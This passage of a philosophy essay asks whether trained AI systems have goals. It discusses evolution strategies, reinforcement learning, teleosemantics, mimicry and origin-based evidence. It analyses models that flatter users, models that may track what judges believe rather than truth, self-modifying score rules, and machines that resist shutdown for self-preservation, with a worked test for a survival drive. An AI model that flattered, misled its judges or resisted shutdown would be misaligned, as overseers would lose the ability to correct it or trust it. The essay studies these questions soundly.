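A defender of premise 1 can also reply that evolution and gradient descent are different processes even if they follow the same path, because evolution produces losers while gradient descent only calculates a slope. This could matter on Millikan's definition, which requires competition with actual rivals. But it would make having a goal depend on a small difference in method. A walker in fog can find the way downhill by testing the ground with one foot or by reading the slope from a map, and it would be surprising if a system could acquire a goal through a process like the first but not the second.

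### Evolving language models

Until recently, engineers had evolved all of a network's weights only when the network was fairly small. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to language models with billions of weights. At each step the computer makes 30 copies of a model, changes every weight in each copy slightly at random, and scores the copies on a task. It then scales each copy's changes by how far that copy scored above or below the mean, averages the 30 results, and applies a small amount of that average to the original model, rather than keeping the best copy.

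One task was Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, improved from 10% to 60.5%, while the best result from conventional reinforcement learning, which uses gradients, was 32.5%. Earlier work of this kind had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks.

Engineers choose between evolution and gradient descent for practical reasons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution to make a model's answers agree with its reports about its own knowledge, because standard training couldn't calculate a gradient across the two separate replies. The models had first learned language by gradient descent, so a single model's weights can come from both processes. Some philosophers wouldn't see much difference between the two, since Goldstein and Levinstein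 (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, count ordinary training as a kind of selection.

Unlike the three heating controllers, real models trained by the two methods don't end up as identical programs. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same model both ways. On Countdown the evolved version scored 75.1% and the other 74.5%, but evolution had moved the weights 87 times as far, in an almost unrelated direction. Hoy and colleagues attribute most of the extra distance to a random walk along directions that hardly affect the task.

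After training on four tasks in a row, the evolved model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the other model's rose to 78.3%. So a model's origin can affect what it does, as the causal reading implies. But it does so through the weights, and anyone with the weights could run the test without knowing which method produced them.

This method may not be selection. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that for long stretches of training all 30 copies were worse than the original model, but the model kept improving.

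A heating controller can do the same. Suppose its set point is 19, with an error of 1, and the computer tries 14 and 24, which have errors of 36 and 16. Both are worse than the original, but 24 is less bad than 14, which suggests that the set point should go up. If the computer raises it to 19.5, the error falls to 0.25. In a language model, a large random change nearly always does harm, but some changes do less harm than others, and averaging 30 of them reduces the noise. Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a small step toward only the best of the 30 copies. The model still improved, but by less.

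A horse breeder couldn't use this method. The computer discards every copy, including the best one, and also moves the model away from the changes in copies that scored below average. Millikan's definition seems to require that the improved model be a copy of a variant that did well, and it isn't. But the changes it inherits do depend on which variants did better than their rivals. A defender of premise 1 has to decide whether that is enough, though the model will play Countdown the same way whatever they decide.

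## Do trained AI systems have goals of their own?

Developers who train a language model choose its general layout, the text it learns from and how to score its answers, but they don't write the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Gradient descent adjusts those numbers, as it adjusted the set point of heating controller C, but nobody can read a target off any one number in a language model. This is a problem for premise 2, that engineers put the goals into an engineered system.

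### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted". A page on the book's website, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, explains that experts may know a lot about the growing process, but people know very little about the inner workings of what grows. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes a similar comparison with a tomato plant, which people can grow by planting a seed, watering it and weeding around it without knowing how the plant works.

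Researchers have begun to explain how language models represent concepts and carry out some simple tasks. But when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding what happens inside AI models, researchers at leading AI companies rejected the claim, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also on the book's website.

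Yudkowsky and Soares think that grown systems are likely to want things nobody chose. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they compare such systems to squirrels. An ancestral squirrel with a slight urge to hide nuts was a little more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread. A squirrel that planned how to pass on its genes might have done better, but planning takes a sophisticated brain, and the urge evolved first. Gradient descent likewise tends to strengthen whatever most easily improves the score. Training often rewarded models for flattering users, and Yudkowsky and Soares think some models ended up with something like a basic drive to flatter, which goes wrong when a user is at risk of psychosis.

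If a model does have such a drive, premise 2 is true only in a weak sense. The developers caused the drive, but they didn't choose it and may be trying to remove it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers fill the role of natural selection, not of an engineer. This seems exaggerated. Developers are more like dog breeders, because they study each model and change how they train the next one. Natural selection involves no such study or planning.

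A system doesn't necessarily have goals just because it was grown. Gradient descent also produced AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and few people would say that AlexNet wants anything. A flattering model may just produce compliments out of habit, wherever training made them likely, without aiming at anyone's approval. If it did aim at approval, we would expect it to change tactics with a user who hates compliments.

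### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) proposes a way to tell which trained systems have goals. He agrees with defenders of premise 1 that a system needs the right history, but he thinks some machines have it because of how they learned.

In supervised learning, a system learns by copying correct answers. AlexNet receives a photograph and gives each category a probability. The computer compares the result with the correct label, say "panda", and adjusts the network to make that label more likely next time. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which photograph comes next.

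In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and faces a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It isn't given the correct answer. Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the screen image and the score. In such games, a move that earns no points may be the only way to reach the part of the game where points can be earned.

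DQN learns to make such moves by a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts its old estimate to reduce the error.

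Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a doorway. It can pick up a crumb for a reward of 1, which ends the exercise, or go down a corridor for no reward. At the far end it can clean a rug for a reward of 10, which also ends the exercise. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half of the error.

- On the first trip, the error for the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the robot's estimate for the corridor stays at 0. When it cleans the rug, the error is 10, and its estimate for cleaning the rug rises to 5.
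- On the second trip, the error for the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the corridor rises to 2.25.

The estimate for the crumb will never exceed 1, so the robot now chooses the corridor, and it does so because of where the corridor leads.

Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. On his account, a system is an agent, and so has goals, if two conditions hold:

- It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
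- That process is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

AlexNet meets only the first condition. That would be enough to make it an agent on Dretske's theory, so Butlin thinks the theory is too broad. He accepts that parts of AlexNet have functions, since training preserved them for their effects. But a goal belongs to a whole system, because the whole system acts, is affected by the consequences and acts again.

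Butlin's account has some surprising implications. A robot that works out the best route through a maze using a map from its programmer isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. Neither is a program that learns by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A gambler who did the same thing would clearly be trying to win, though Butlin could reply that the gambler's goal comes from a lifetime of other learning.

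### A copy that behaves the same

Suppose engineers record what the cleaning robot does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. A robot controlled by this network also goes down the corridor and cleans the rug, but Butlin says only the first robot is an agent.

The first robot learned to take the corridor because it leads to the rug. The second learned that "corridor" is the correct answer for doorways, and its training would have gone the same way if there had been no rug. The rug matters here only because it helped determine the training examples. Butlin concludes that whether a system is an agent depends on its history as well as its present dispositions, and he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent on first appearing.

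The robots have different histories, but the example may be persuasive partly because they also differ now. The first robot stores estimates of future reward. If the second stores only a list of correct moves, someone who thinks goals depend on a system's present state could also say that only the first has one. To test whether history matters by itself, we would have to suppose that the second network ended up with exactly the same numbers as the first. It is then much harder to believe that only one of the robots is trying to reach the rug.

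Butlin considers defining actions by their immediate causes, such as reasoning on the spot. He objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it responds, so the definition wouldn't separate them. That is a good objection to a definition based on reasoning, but DQN's outputs depend on estimates of what each action will lead to, whereas AlexNet's depend on estimates of what is in a picture. An engineer could find this out without knowing how either program learned.

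### Today's language models

Developers of language models use both kinds of training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word (or part of a word) in existing text, and the training process adjusts it to make the correct word more likely. This is much like supervised learning, since the model's predictions don't change the text it will see. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training isn't an agent, however fluent it is.

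Developers then usually adjust the model further, for example by reinforcement learning with rewards based on people's judgements of its answers. Whether this meets Butlin's condition depends on what counts as an output. If a whole answer is one output and the reward follows immediately, the model is like the program choosing among slot machines. If each word is an output, each output changes what the model reads next, and training can favour a word because it leads to a better ending.

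Models that learn from long tasks are an easier case. A model might write a program, run a test, read the error message and try again, receiving a reward only if the program ends up working. Its actions affect what it sees next, and training favours steps that lead to reward later. On Butlin's account, such a model has goals, so his version of the historical theory contradicts the conclusion of the origin argument.

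Butlin's account has odder consequences for other models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to reinforcement learning that gives similar results. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. If the pairs come from a fixed collection, the model's answers don't affect its later training data. Butlin's account could therefore imply that one chatbot has goals while a rival that behaves almost identically has none. Developers also train small models to imitate the answers of larger ones, so systems much like Butlin's second robot are already in use.

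His account doesn't settle what a model's goal is, either. Training favours actions that increase reward, which suggests that the goal is reward. But a model that learned to flatter might keep flattering even when flattery brought no reward, which would suggest that the goal is flattery. Pietroski's kimu raise the same difficulty, because they avoid predators by seeking out something red.

### Can training give a model's states meaning?

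If wanting something involves representing it, a model that wants to fix a program must have internal states that are about the program. Teleosemantics uses selection to explain what such states are about, so its defenders have to decide whether training counts as selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein think training resembles evolution, because arrangements of a network's weights that reduce its errors tend to persist, much as useful traits do in a population. They acknowledge that mutations are random, while training changes the weights in whichever direction lowers the error. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes set a standard for what counts as normal and abnormal performance. They seem right, especially since evolution and gradient descent can follow the same average path.

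Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in more detail how training on text alone could give a model internal states that refer to things such as coconuts or uranium. On their view, such a state must carry information about the thing and must have been selected for doing so.

Text can supply the information because people wrote it in response to the world. The model's link to uranium is indirect, as is most people's. Selection is harder to establish, because predicting words seems to require only knowledge of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. If judges compare a model's answers and always prefer the more accurate one, training strengthens internal states that help the model get facts right, so those states acquire the function of tracking facts. A model can have such states and still make things up, since a state can fail to perform its function.

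They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board. It developed an internal record of which squares were empty and which held each player's pieces. When researchers changed the owner of one piece in this record, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

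Goldstein and Levinstein describe further evidence. Researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal states, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Another version of the network never saw games from one of the four possible openings during training, but it did just as well on those games as on the others.

The experiments give good reason to think that the network represents the board, but they would give the same results on an exact duplicate that had never been trained. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that such a duplicate would represent anything. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained large language model whose random starting numbers happen to match a trained model's exactly. On their view, its states have no functions, so nothing makes its outputs correct or incorrect, though even a little training would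 begin to change this.

Suppose someone asks both models for the capital of Australia, and both print "Sydney". The trained model has made a mistake, but on this view the Swamp LLM hasn't, even though a pupil who copied the Swamp LLM's answer into an exam would lose a mark. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the mistake is the pupil's, but then the theory no longer explains why the pupil shouldn't have relied on the model.

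They also consider a less extreme case, in which a model goes through pre-training only and by luck ends up exactly like one that has also learned from people's judgements. It may represent some things because of its pre-training, but its states would lack any meaning that the other model's states got from the later training.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a model's states have meaning, when pre-training accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate. Some very simple animals have states with meaning, and a complex system could produce impressive results without having any.

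Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining organisms that selection had favoured for things like feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu thinks it loses its force when a system was selected for producing adequate language.

Training for factual accuracy partly answers this, since accuracy depends on more than language. But judges can reward only what seems accurate to them. A false answer that convinces every judge gets the same reward as a true one, so the internal states may have the function of tracking what people will believe rather than what is true. As with the frog, the history of selection fits both descriptions. Researchers could help decide between them by testing what the model does when it has information its judges lack.

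Coelho Mollo and Millière later wrote on a philosophy blog that the best theory of meaning for neural networks may differ from theories developed for living things, and that a model's internal states might not match human concepts. They don't claim that their original theory, even if right, would mean that language models have minds, and a model could represent the world in great detail without wanting anything.

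### Functions without a history of selection

Some philosophers hold that a thing's function depends on what people intend it to do. This account works for windscreen wipers, but nobody intended a particular group of artificial neurons to do anything. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the components of an opaque network have no functions derived from intentions, because its engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

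*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, replies that people can give a component a function without knowing that the component exists. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The plates help it survive, so on this view forming them was the minerals' function.

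The paper applies the idea to AI in two steps. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. Anything a component does that helps the system serve that purpose is then a function of that component. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, and one component helps by keeping track of dates, then tracking dates is a function of that component, even if training originally favoured the component for something else.

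This account avoids the strange verdict on the Swamp LLM. As soon as someone uses it to answer questions about geography, the answer "Sydney" is a mistake. The account also suits engineers repairing a model, who usually want to know how its parts contribute to its current job and may care little about how those parts helped during training.

A model's deployment function, the job people use it for, doesn't show that the model has goals of its own. That function depends on what people want from the model, as the purpose of Dennett's coin detector depends on what people want from it. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to explain its fees, but the chatbot keeps steering customers into complimenting its writing. The chatbot is failing at the job the bank gave it. To find out whether it is also succeeding at a goal of its own, we have to look beyond the bank's intentions.

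### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they choose their actions if those actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

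One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 90% and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it tries to go left, its chance is only 0.3, so it should go right.

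Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. Trying to go left now gives it a 70% chance of reaching the cheese. If the mouse has had time to learn about the ice and wants the cheese, it will start trying to go left, while a clockwork mouse that always heads right won't change. Both mice behaved the same way before the ice got worse, but only the real mouse was going right to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that uses experiments to identify which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

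Under this definition, the process that creates a system can be an agent or part of one, even when the system alone isn't. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they say the training process is an agent, but a program that can no longer learn usually isn't, because it would behave differently only if someone retrained it.

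Butlin thinks programs that have stopped learning are still agents, because the right kind of learning still explains what they do. Kenton and colleagues instead widen what they count as the system until it includes something that can adapt. Neither view requires natural selection, and Kenton and colleagues don't always need to consider how a system came to exist. For example, an ordinary person usually adapts when told that the situation has changed, and so would Swampman.

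A language model can sometimes do this too. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. Suppose a model manages files, and someone tells it that the "archive" and "delete" commands have swapped effects. If it switches which command it uses and still keeps the right files, it has passed a small version of the mouse's test without further training. Kenton and colleagues said only that trained programs are not agents "in general", so such a model may well be an agent by itself under their definition.

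Passing one test of this kind would show that the model was pursuing a goal in Kenton and colleagues' sense. But the model might have the goal of keeping the right files only while it had the user's instructions. To find out whether it has more lasting goals, researchers have to change the instructions and see what stays the same.

### Tests for stable goals

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, whether a language model has desires depends mainly on whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They thought models' behavior in games suggested planning, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

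Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can fit its choices. They found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better than smaller models' did, and that a simple probe could predict a model's preferences from its internal states. Some models had preferences that their developers presumably didn't want, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on nationality.

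*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether models consistently express the values of particular cultures, and reached a more sceptical conclusion. Presenting the questions differently could change the models' answers considerably, so a neat ranking from one questionnaire is weak evidence of a lasting goal. This doesn't show that models have no preferences, since people's answers to surveys also depend on wording.

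Both studies also relied mostly on choices that didn't require the models to give anything up. A more informative test would be whether a model keeps pursuing the same outcome through a long task, especially when its instructions don't mention that outcome and an obstacle makes it harder to reach. Models have changed a lot since early 2025, so newer ones might do better or worse. Still, the researchers were able to look for preferences without knowing how the models had acquired them.

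### Is a trained character the model's own?

Even if a model passed every test for stable goals, someone could say that those goals still belonged to its developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses this in the constitution it published in January 2026. The document describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. The constitution points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. Anthropic hopes that Claude's choices can still be its own, at least in the sense that they express who Claude is coherently and rationally and that Claude endorses them. The company also doesn't assume that traits training happens to produce are more truly Claude's than traits Anthropic chose.

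The company's reasoning is sound on this point, though it isn't a neutral judge. Someone whose parents taught her to be honest can be honest in her own right, and she would be no more honest if they had taught her by accident. Coherence and endorsement are also features of a system as it is now, so an exact duplicate of Claude would have them to the same degree.

Endorsement is a doubtful test for a language model, however. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, and acknowledges that Claude's agreement with the document is therefore not strong evidence that the document is right. A model trained on a different document would probably agree with that one. Many people would also have different values if they had grown up elsewhere, but their parents couldn't repeatedly adjust their brains until they agreed. Claude's statements about its values aren't enough to show that it has them, so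 researchers would also have to test whether it acts on them in situations unlike those in its training.

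## When is origin good evidence about what a thing is like now?

Knowing how Anthropic trained Claude changes what we can learn from Claude's statements about its values, even if goals depend only on a system's present state. Someone who rejects premise 1 may therefore still have good reasons to ask where a system came from, though some reasons for asking are bad.

### The genetic fallacy

In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler accused a popular history of philosophy of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", where "genetic" refers to origins, not genes. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed the mistake in a 1934 textbook and are often credited with the name "genetic fallacy". *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) reports that the term originally meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with its history. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward,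 2010) connects the fallacy with Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone discovers an idea and what justifies it. For example, a chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but only experiments can show whether that structure is correct.

The term "genetic fallacy" now usually covers any attempt to judge a belief by its source. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows she'll lose the election otherwise. It would be a mistake to infer from this that her position is wrong, or to infer that it was right if she had held it even though it hurt her campaign.

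Some writers use the term more broadly to mean confusing a thing's origin with its nature. One textbook's example is a person who objects to wedding rings because they once symbolised ankle chains. The origin argument can look like the same mistake.

The charge of genetic fallacy is fair against someone who says, without further argument, that a robot can't want anything because it came from a factory. It isn't fair against Millikan, who argues that only history can explain why a diseased heart is supposed to pump. She may be wrong, but a critic has to answer her argument, not just name a fallacy. It is reasonable to conclude that a banknote is counterfeit because a criminal printed it in a garage. Klement allows a similar exception because, on many theories, a word's causal history helps to fix its meaning, so history can affect what a belief means and therefore whether it is true.

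### When reasoning from origins is sound

Suppose you believe that the cat is on the mat. If you formed the belief by looking at the mat in daylight from a few feet away, it is probably true, because people who look at things in those conditions are nearly always right. Klement thinks this is good reasoning from the origin of a belief to its truth.

Now suppose you decided where the cat is by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Your belief could still be true, since a random answer is often correct. To show that the belief is probably false, a critic would have to show that it came from a process that is usually wrong, and such processes are rare. So origins can support a belief more easily than they can refute one.

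Natural selection reliably produces creatures that try to stay alive, so learning that a creature evolved is a good reason to expect it to avoid danger. Learning that a machine didn't evolve removes that reason, but it doesn't show that the machine will let people switch it off unless we also know that machines seldom come to resist being switched off through some other process.

Facts about origin can also weaken other evidence. In Klement's example, we see a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and infer that he'll buy something. The inference is reasonable until we notice that he is wearing a ski mask and carrying a pistol. Likewise, if someone defends a moral theory by saying that its truth best explains our moral intuitions, a critic can suggest that our upbringing explains them better. The theory may still be true, but the intuitions no longer give it much support.

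### Screening off

Once a chemist has tested a mushroom for poisons and knows what it contains, its origin adds no further evidence about whether it is safe. The contents are then said to *screen off* the origin.

Someone who thinks that goals depend only on a system's present state can make the same claim about them:

P(goal | origin, full present state) = P(goal | full present state)

Suppose the probability that a system has a certain goal is the same whether we are given both its origin and everything about its present state, or only its present state. Then a person who knew everything about a robot as it is now could ignore who built it when judging whether it has that goal.

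A constitutive theorist rejects the equation. Davidson's body is in some exact physical state as he stands by the swamp. On Millikan's view, the probability that something in that state wants to get out of the rain is close to 1 if it has had an ordinary human history, and 0 if lightning has just assembled it. So the left side of the equation varies with origin, while the right side can't. Using the equation as an argument against her would assume that she's wrong.

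The disagreement hardly matters for foxes. A fox's body contains so many traces of its history (far more than a diamond does) that anyone who knew its full state would be almost certain it had evolved. They would be wrong only if the fox were an accidental duplicate. Duplicates are much easier to make in software, as the heating controllers showed, and Butlin's copied cleaning robot comes close to being one. Even then, both sides should predict the same behaviour from the same present state, and disagree only about whether to call that behaviour pursuing a goal.

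In practice, nobody knows everything about a fox or a robot, and even the developers of a language model only partly understand its parameters. Until they understand them fully, they can learn things about the model from its origin that they don't know from studying its present state.

### A worked example

A survival drive, as used here, is a lasting tendency to keep oneself in existence, whatever else one is doing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any testing we give an evolved creature a 0.95 chance of having one and a machine a 0.2 chance.

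We then give the machine an opportunity to prevent its own shutdown, and it passes the test if it does so. Suppose 90% of systems with a survival drive pass, and 10% of systems without one pass. A system with the drive is then nine times as likely to pass as a system without it.

Out of 1,000 such machines, 200 have the drive and 180 of those pass. Of the 800 without it, 80 pass. So 260 machines pass, and the chance that one of them has the drive is 180/260, or about 0.69. If those 260 machines take a second, independent test, 162 of the 180 with the drive pass again, as do 8 of the 80 without it. The chance that a machine that passed both tests has the drive is 162/170, or about 0.95, which is about where the evolved creature started before any tests.

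The tests have to be independent for this to work. If a machine without the drive passes one test because of a badly worded instruction, it will probably pass other tests that use the same instruction.

Now suppose engineers trained the machine to imitate creatures that pass. A machine without the drive might then also pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 machines, 180 with the drive and 720 without it would pass, so the chance that a machine that passes has the drive is 180/900, which is the 0.2 we started with.

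| | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved creature | 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Machine | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Machine trained to imitate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Origin sets the starting probability, which a couple of good tests can outweigh. It can also make a test worthless, no matter how often it is repeated. Real tests probably fall somewhere between good and worthless. If 60% of the imitators without the drive passed, a single pass would raise the probability that a system has the drive from 0.2 to about 0.27.

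### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) develop this second effect of origin in detail in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They ask whether a system is conscious, but their reasoning is about evidence and applies equally well to what a system wants.

Suppose aliens land and greet us. Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume that they are conscious. Otherwise we would have to believe that humans are among the very few sophisticated creatures in the universe with any experiences, which would make us inexplicably lucky. We shouldn't make the same assumption about a factory-built social robot that greets us just as fluently.

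They explain the difference by comparing the robot to a butterfly. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators have come to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it keeps the same predators away. A monarch's wings are good evidence of poison. A viceroy's are not, because the predators' reaction explains the pattern whether or not the viceroy contains any poison. (The viceroy may in fact be toxic to some predators, but it takes more than a look at its wings to find out.)

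For Schwitzgebel and Pober, mimicry always involves an audience. A mimic has a noticeable feature of the thing it resembles because an audience treats that feature, in the original, as a sign of something else. For example, people who say "hello" usually mean to greet someone. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on does so because children understand the word as a greeting, though the toy doesn't mean to greet anyone.

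They think that language models have the same structure. In pre-training, a model gets credit only for matching text that people wrote. If the text had been different, the model's answers would have been different, even if the world had stayed the same. When it writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, the best explanation is that people have written this, for readers who will understand it. The argument then runs:

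1. When something is a mimic, its resemblance to the original isn't normally enough to show that it has what the resemblance would suggest.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic the features that we treat as signs of consciousness in people.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from those features.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, gives an example that bears more directly on goals, in which mats of jelly in an alien ocean protect themselves by recombining their predators' radio signals. If such a jelly picked up our broadcasts and sent back "take me to your leader", we couldn't conclude that it wanted to meet our leader. Because the jelly evolved, the reason for doubt can't be that it is artificial.

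The argument doesn't support premise 1, because it returns us to our starting probability, which was 0.2 in the example, not 0. It also doesn't cover every machine, since engineers build chess programs to win and self-driving cars to drive safely, not to resemble human players and drivers. Schwitzgebel and Pober say they are neutral on whether history is part of what it is to have a mind, and claim only that it affects what we are justified in believing. Schwitzgebel is less neutral in the essay. If scientists made a fully functional person out of synthetic chemicals and called him Bob, Schwitzgebel hopes most people wouldn't treat Bob's lack of evolutionary history as a reason to deny that he felt pain.

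#### Is it inconsistent to treat a perfect mimic differently?

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a machine's performance matched a person's on every empirical measure, it would be incoherent to attribute consciousness to one and not the other on the basis of that performance. This is right, but we rarely know only how something performs. If two witnesses tell a court the same story in the same words, but one learned it from a lawyer's script, the jury can reasonably trust that witness less.

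#### Could mimicry require the real thing?

A machine might be able to imitate some abilities only by acquiring them. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this and give the example of long-term memory. The obvious way to behave reliably as if one remembers things is to remember them. But a machine can satisfy an easily pleased audience by writing "please don't switch me off" without any drive to survive, because the sentence is common in fiction. It is harder to see how a machine could protect itself for months, against obstacles that nobody has written about, unless something in it kept track of threats to its existence. On a test like that, imitation would lower the likelihood ratio, but not all the way to 1.

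#### What if the training rewards results?

Developers also reward models for correct answers and for finishing tasks, and Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that such models are no longer pure mimics. They still think that imitating text explains most of a model's resemblance to us. They say the argument would no longer apply if developers trained models mainly by rewarding them for achieving things in the world.

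It seems better to apply the argument to one kind of behaviour at a time. Suppose training has rewarded a model thousands of times for getting programs to work. When it tries a fourth way to fix a bug, the best explanation is that persistence has led to working programs, and this explanation doesn't involve an audience. When the same model writes that it enjoyed fixing the bug, that may well be because people write such things. So the argument can leave us with good evidence that a model is trying to fix the bug but almost none about whether it enjoys the work.

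### Do machines lack survival drives because they didn't evolve?

Several writers have used origin to predict that machines won't care about their own survival. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), for example, Telmo Menezes contrasts two kinds of utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes. The designer of a chess program writes its rule explicitly. Evolved creatures have no written rule, but only the kinds that persisted are still here, so Menezes sees persistence as the implicit goal behind hunger, pain and loneliness. He concludes that we should expect a desire to go on existing in anything that evolves, but not in everything intelligent.

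Menezes thought a designed superintelligence would eventually stop doing anything. His example is a puzzle with eight sliding tiles. A program scores 100 − *n* if it has put the tiles in order after *n* moves, and −*n* if it hasn't. If the solution is two moves away, the best possible score is 98. But a program that could rewrite its own scoring rule could give itself an infinite score without moving any tiles.

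This overlooks which rule the program uses for that decision. By its original rule, leaving the tiles out of order scores less than zero, so a program whose goal is to order the tiles has no reason to make the change. Only a program whose goal is the number itself would make it, and such a program might then resist attempts to change the number back. The contrast between explicit and implicit rules also fits language models badly, because a finished model may not contain the rule used to score it in training.

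Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun put the prediction more simply in 2019. Boudry and Friederich summarise this optimistic view as the claim that AI systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance, because natural selection won't have produced those systems. Eric Drexler has similarly argued that selection made organisms fit to survive, while developers select AI systems for their performance on tasks. Boudry's contrast between evolved drives and programmed targets leads to the same expectation.

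These arguments are a good reason to start with a lower probability for machines than for animals. How much lower depends on whether machines can acquire the drive, or something that works like it, in other ways.

#### Competition between AI systems

In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies needn't breed selfish machines, even though it resembles natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from one another's products, replace whole designs at once and choose what to keep with some foresight. Airlines compete too, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid, and regulators punish, airlines that crash.

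Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that an army could select AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. They would also expect AI systems to resist being switched off if the systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power over many generations. So on their account, our protection comes from people controlling which systems get copied, not from the systems being artificial.

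#### Survival as a means to other goals

Boudry and Friederich say that their paper doesn't address a different argument, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it continues to exist, so Omohundro concluded that "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people deliberately build them otherwise.

Suppose a machine needs until Friday to finish a calculation, and someone plans to switch it off on Wednesday. If its only goal is to finish, it has a reason to stop them, even though no ancestor of the machine survived by doing so. This preference differs from an animal's fear of death because the machine would have no reason to resist being switched off once the calculation was done.

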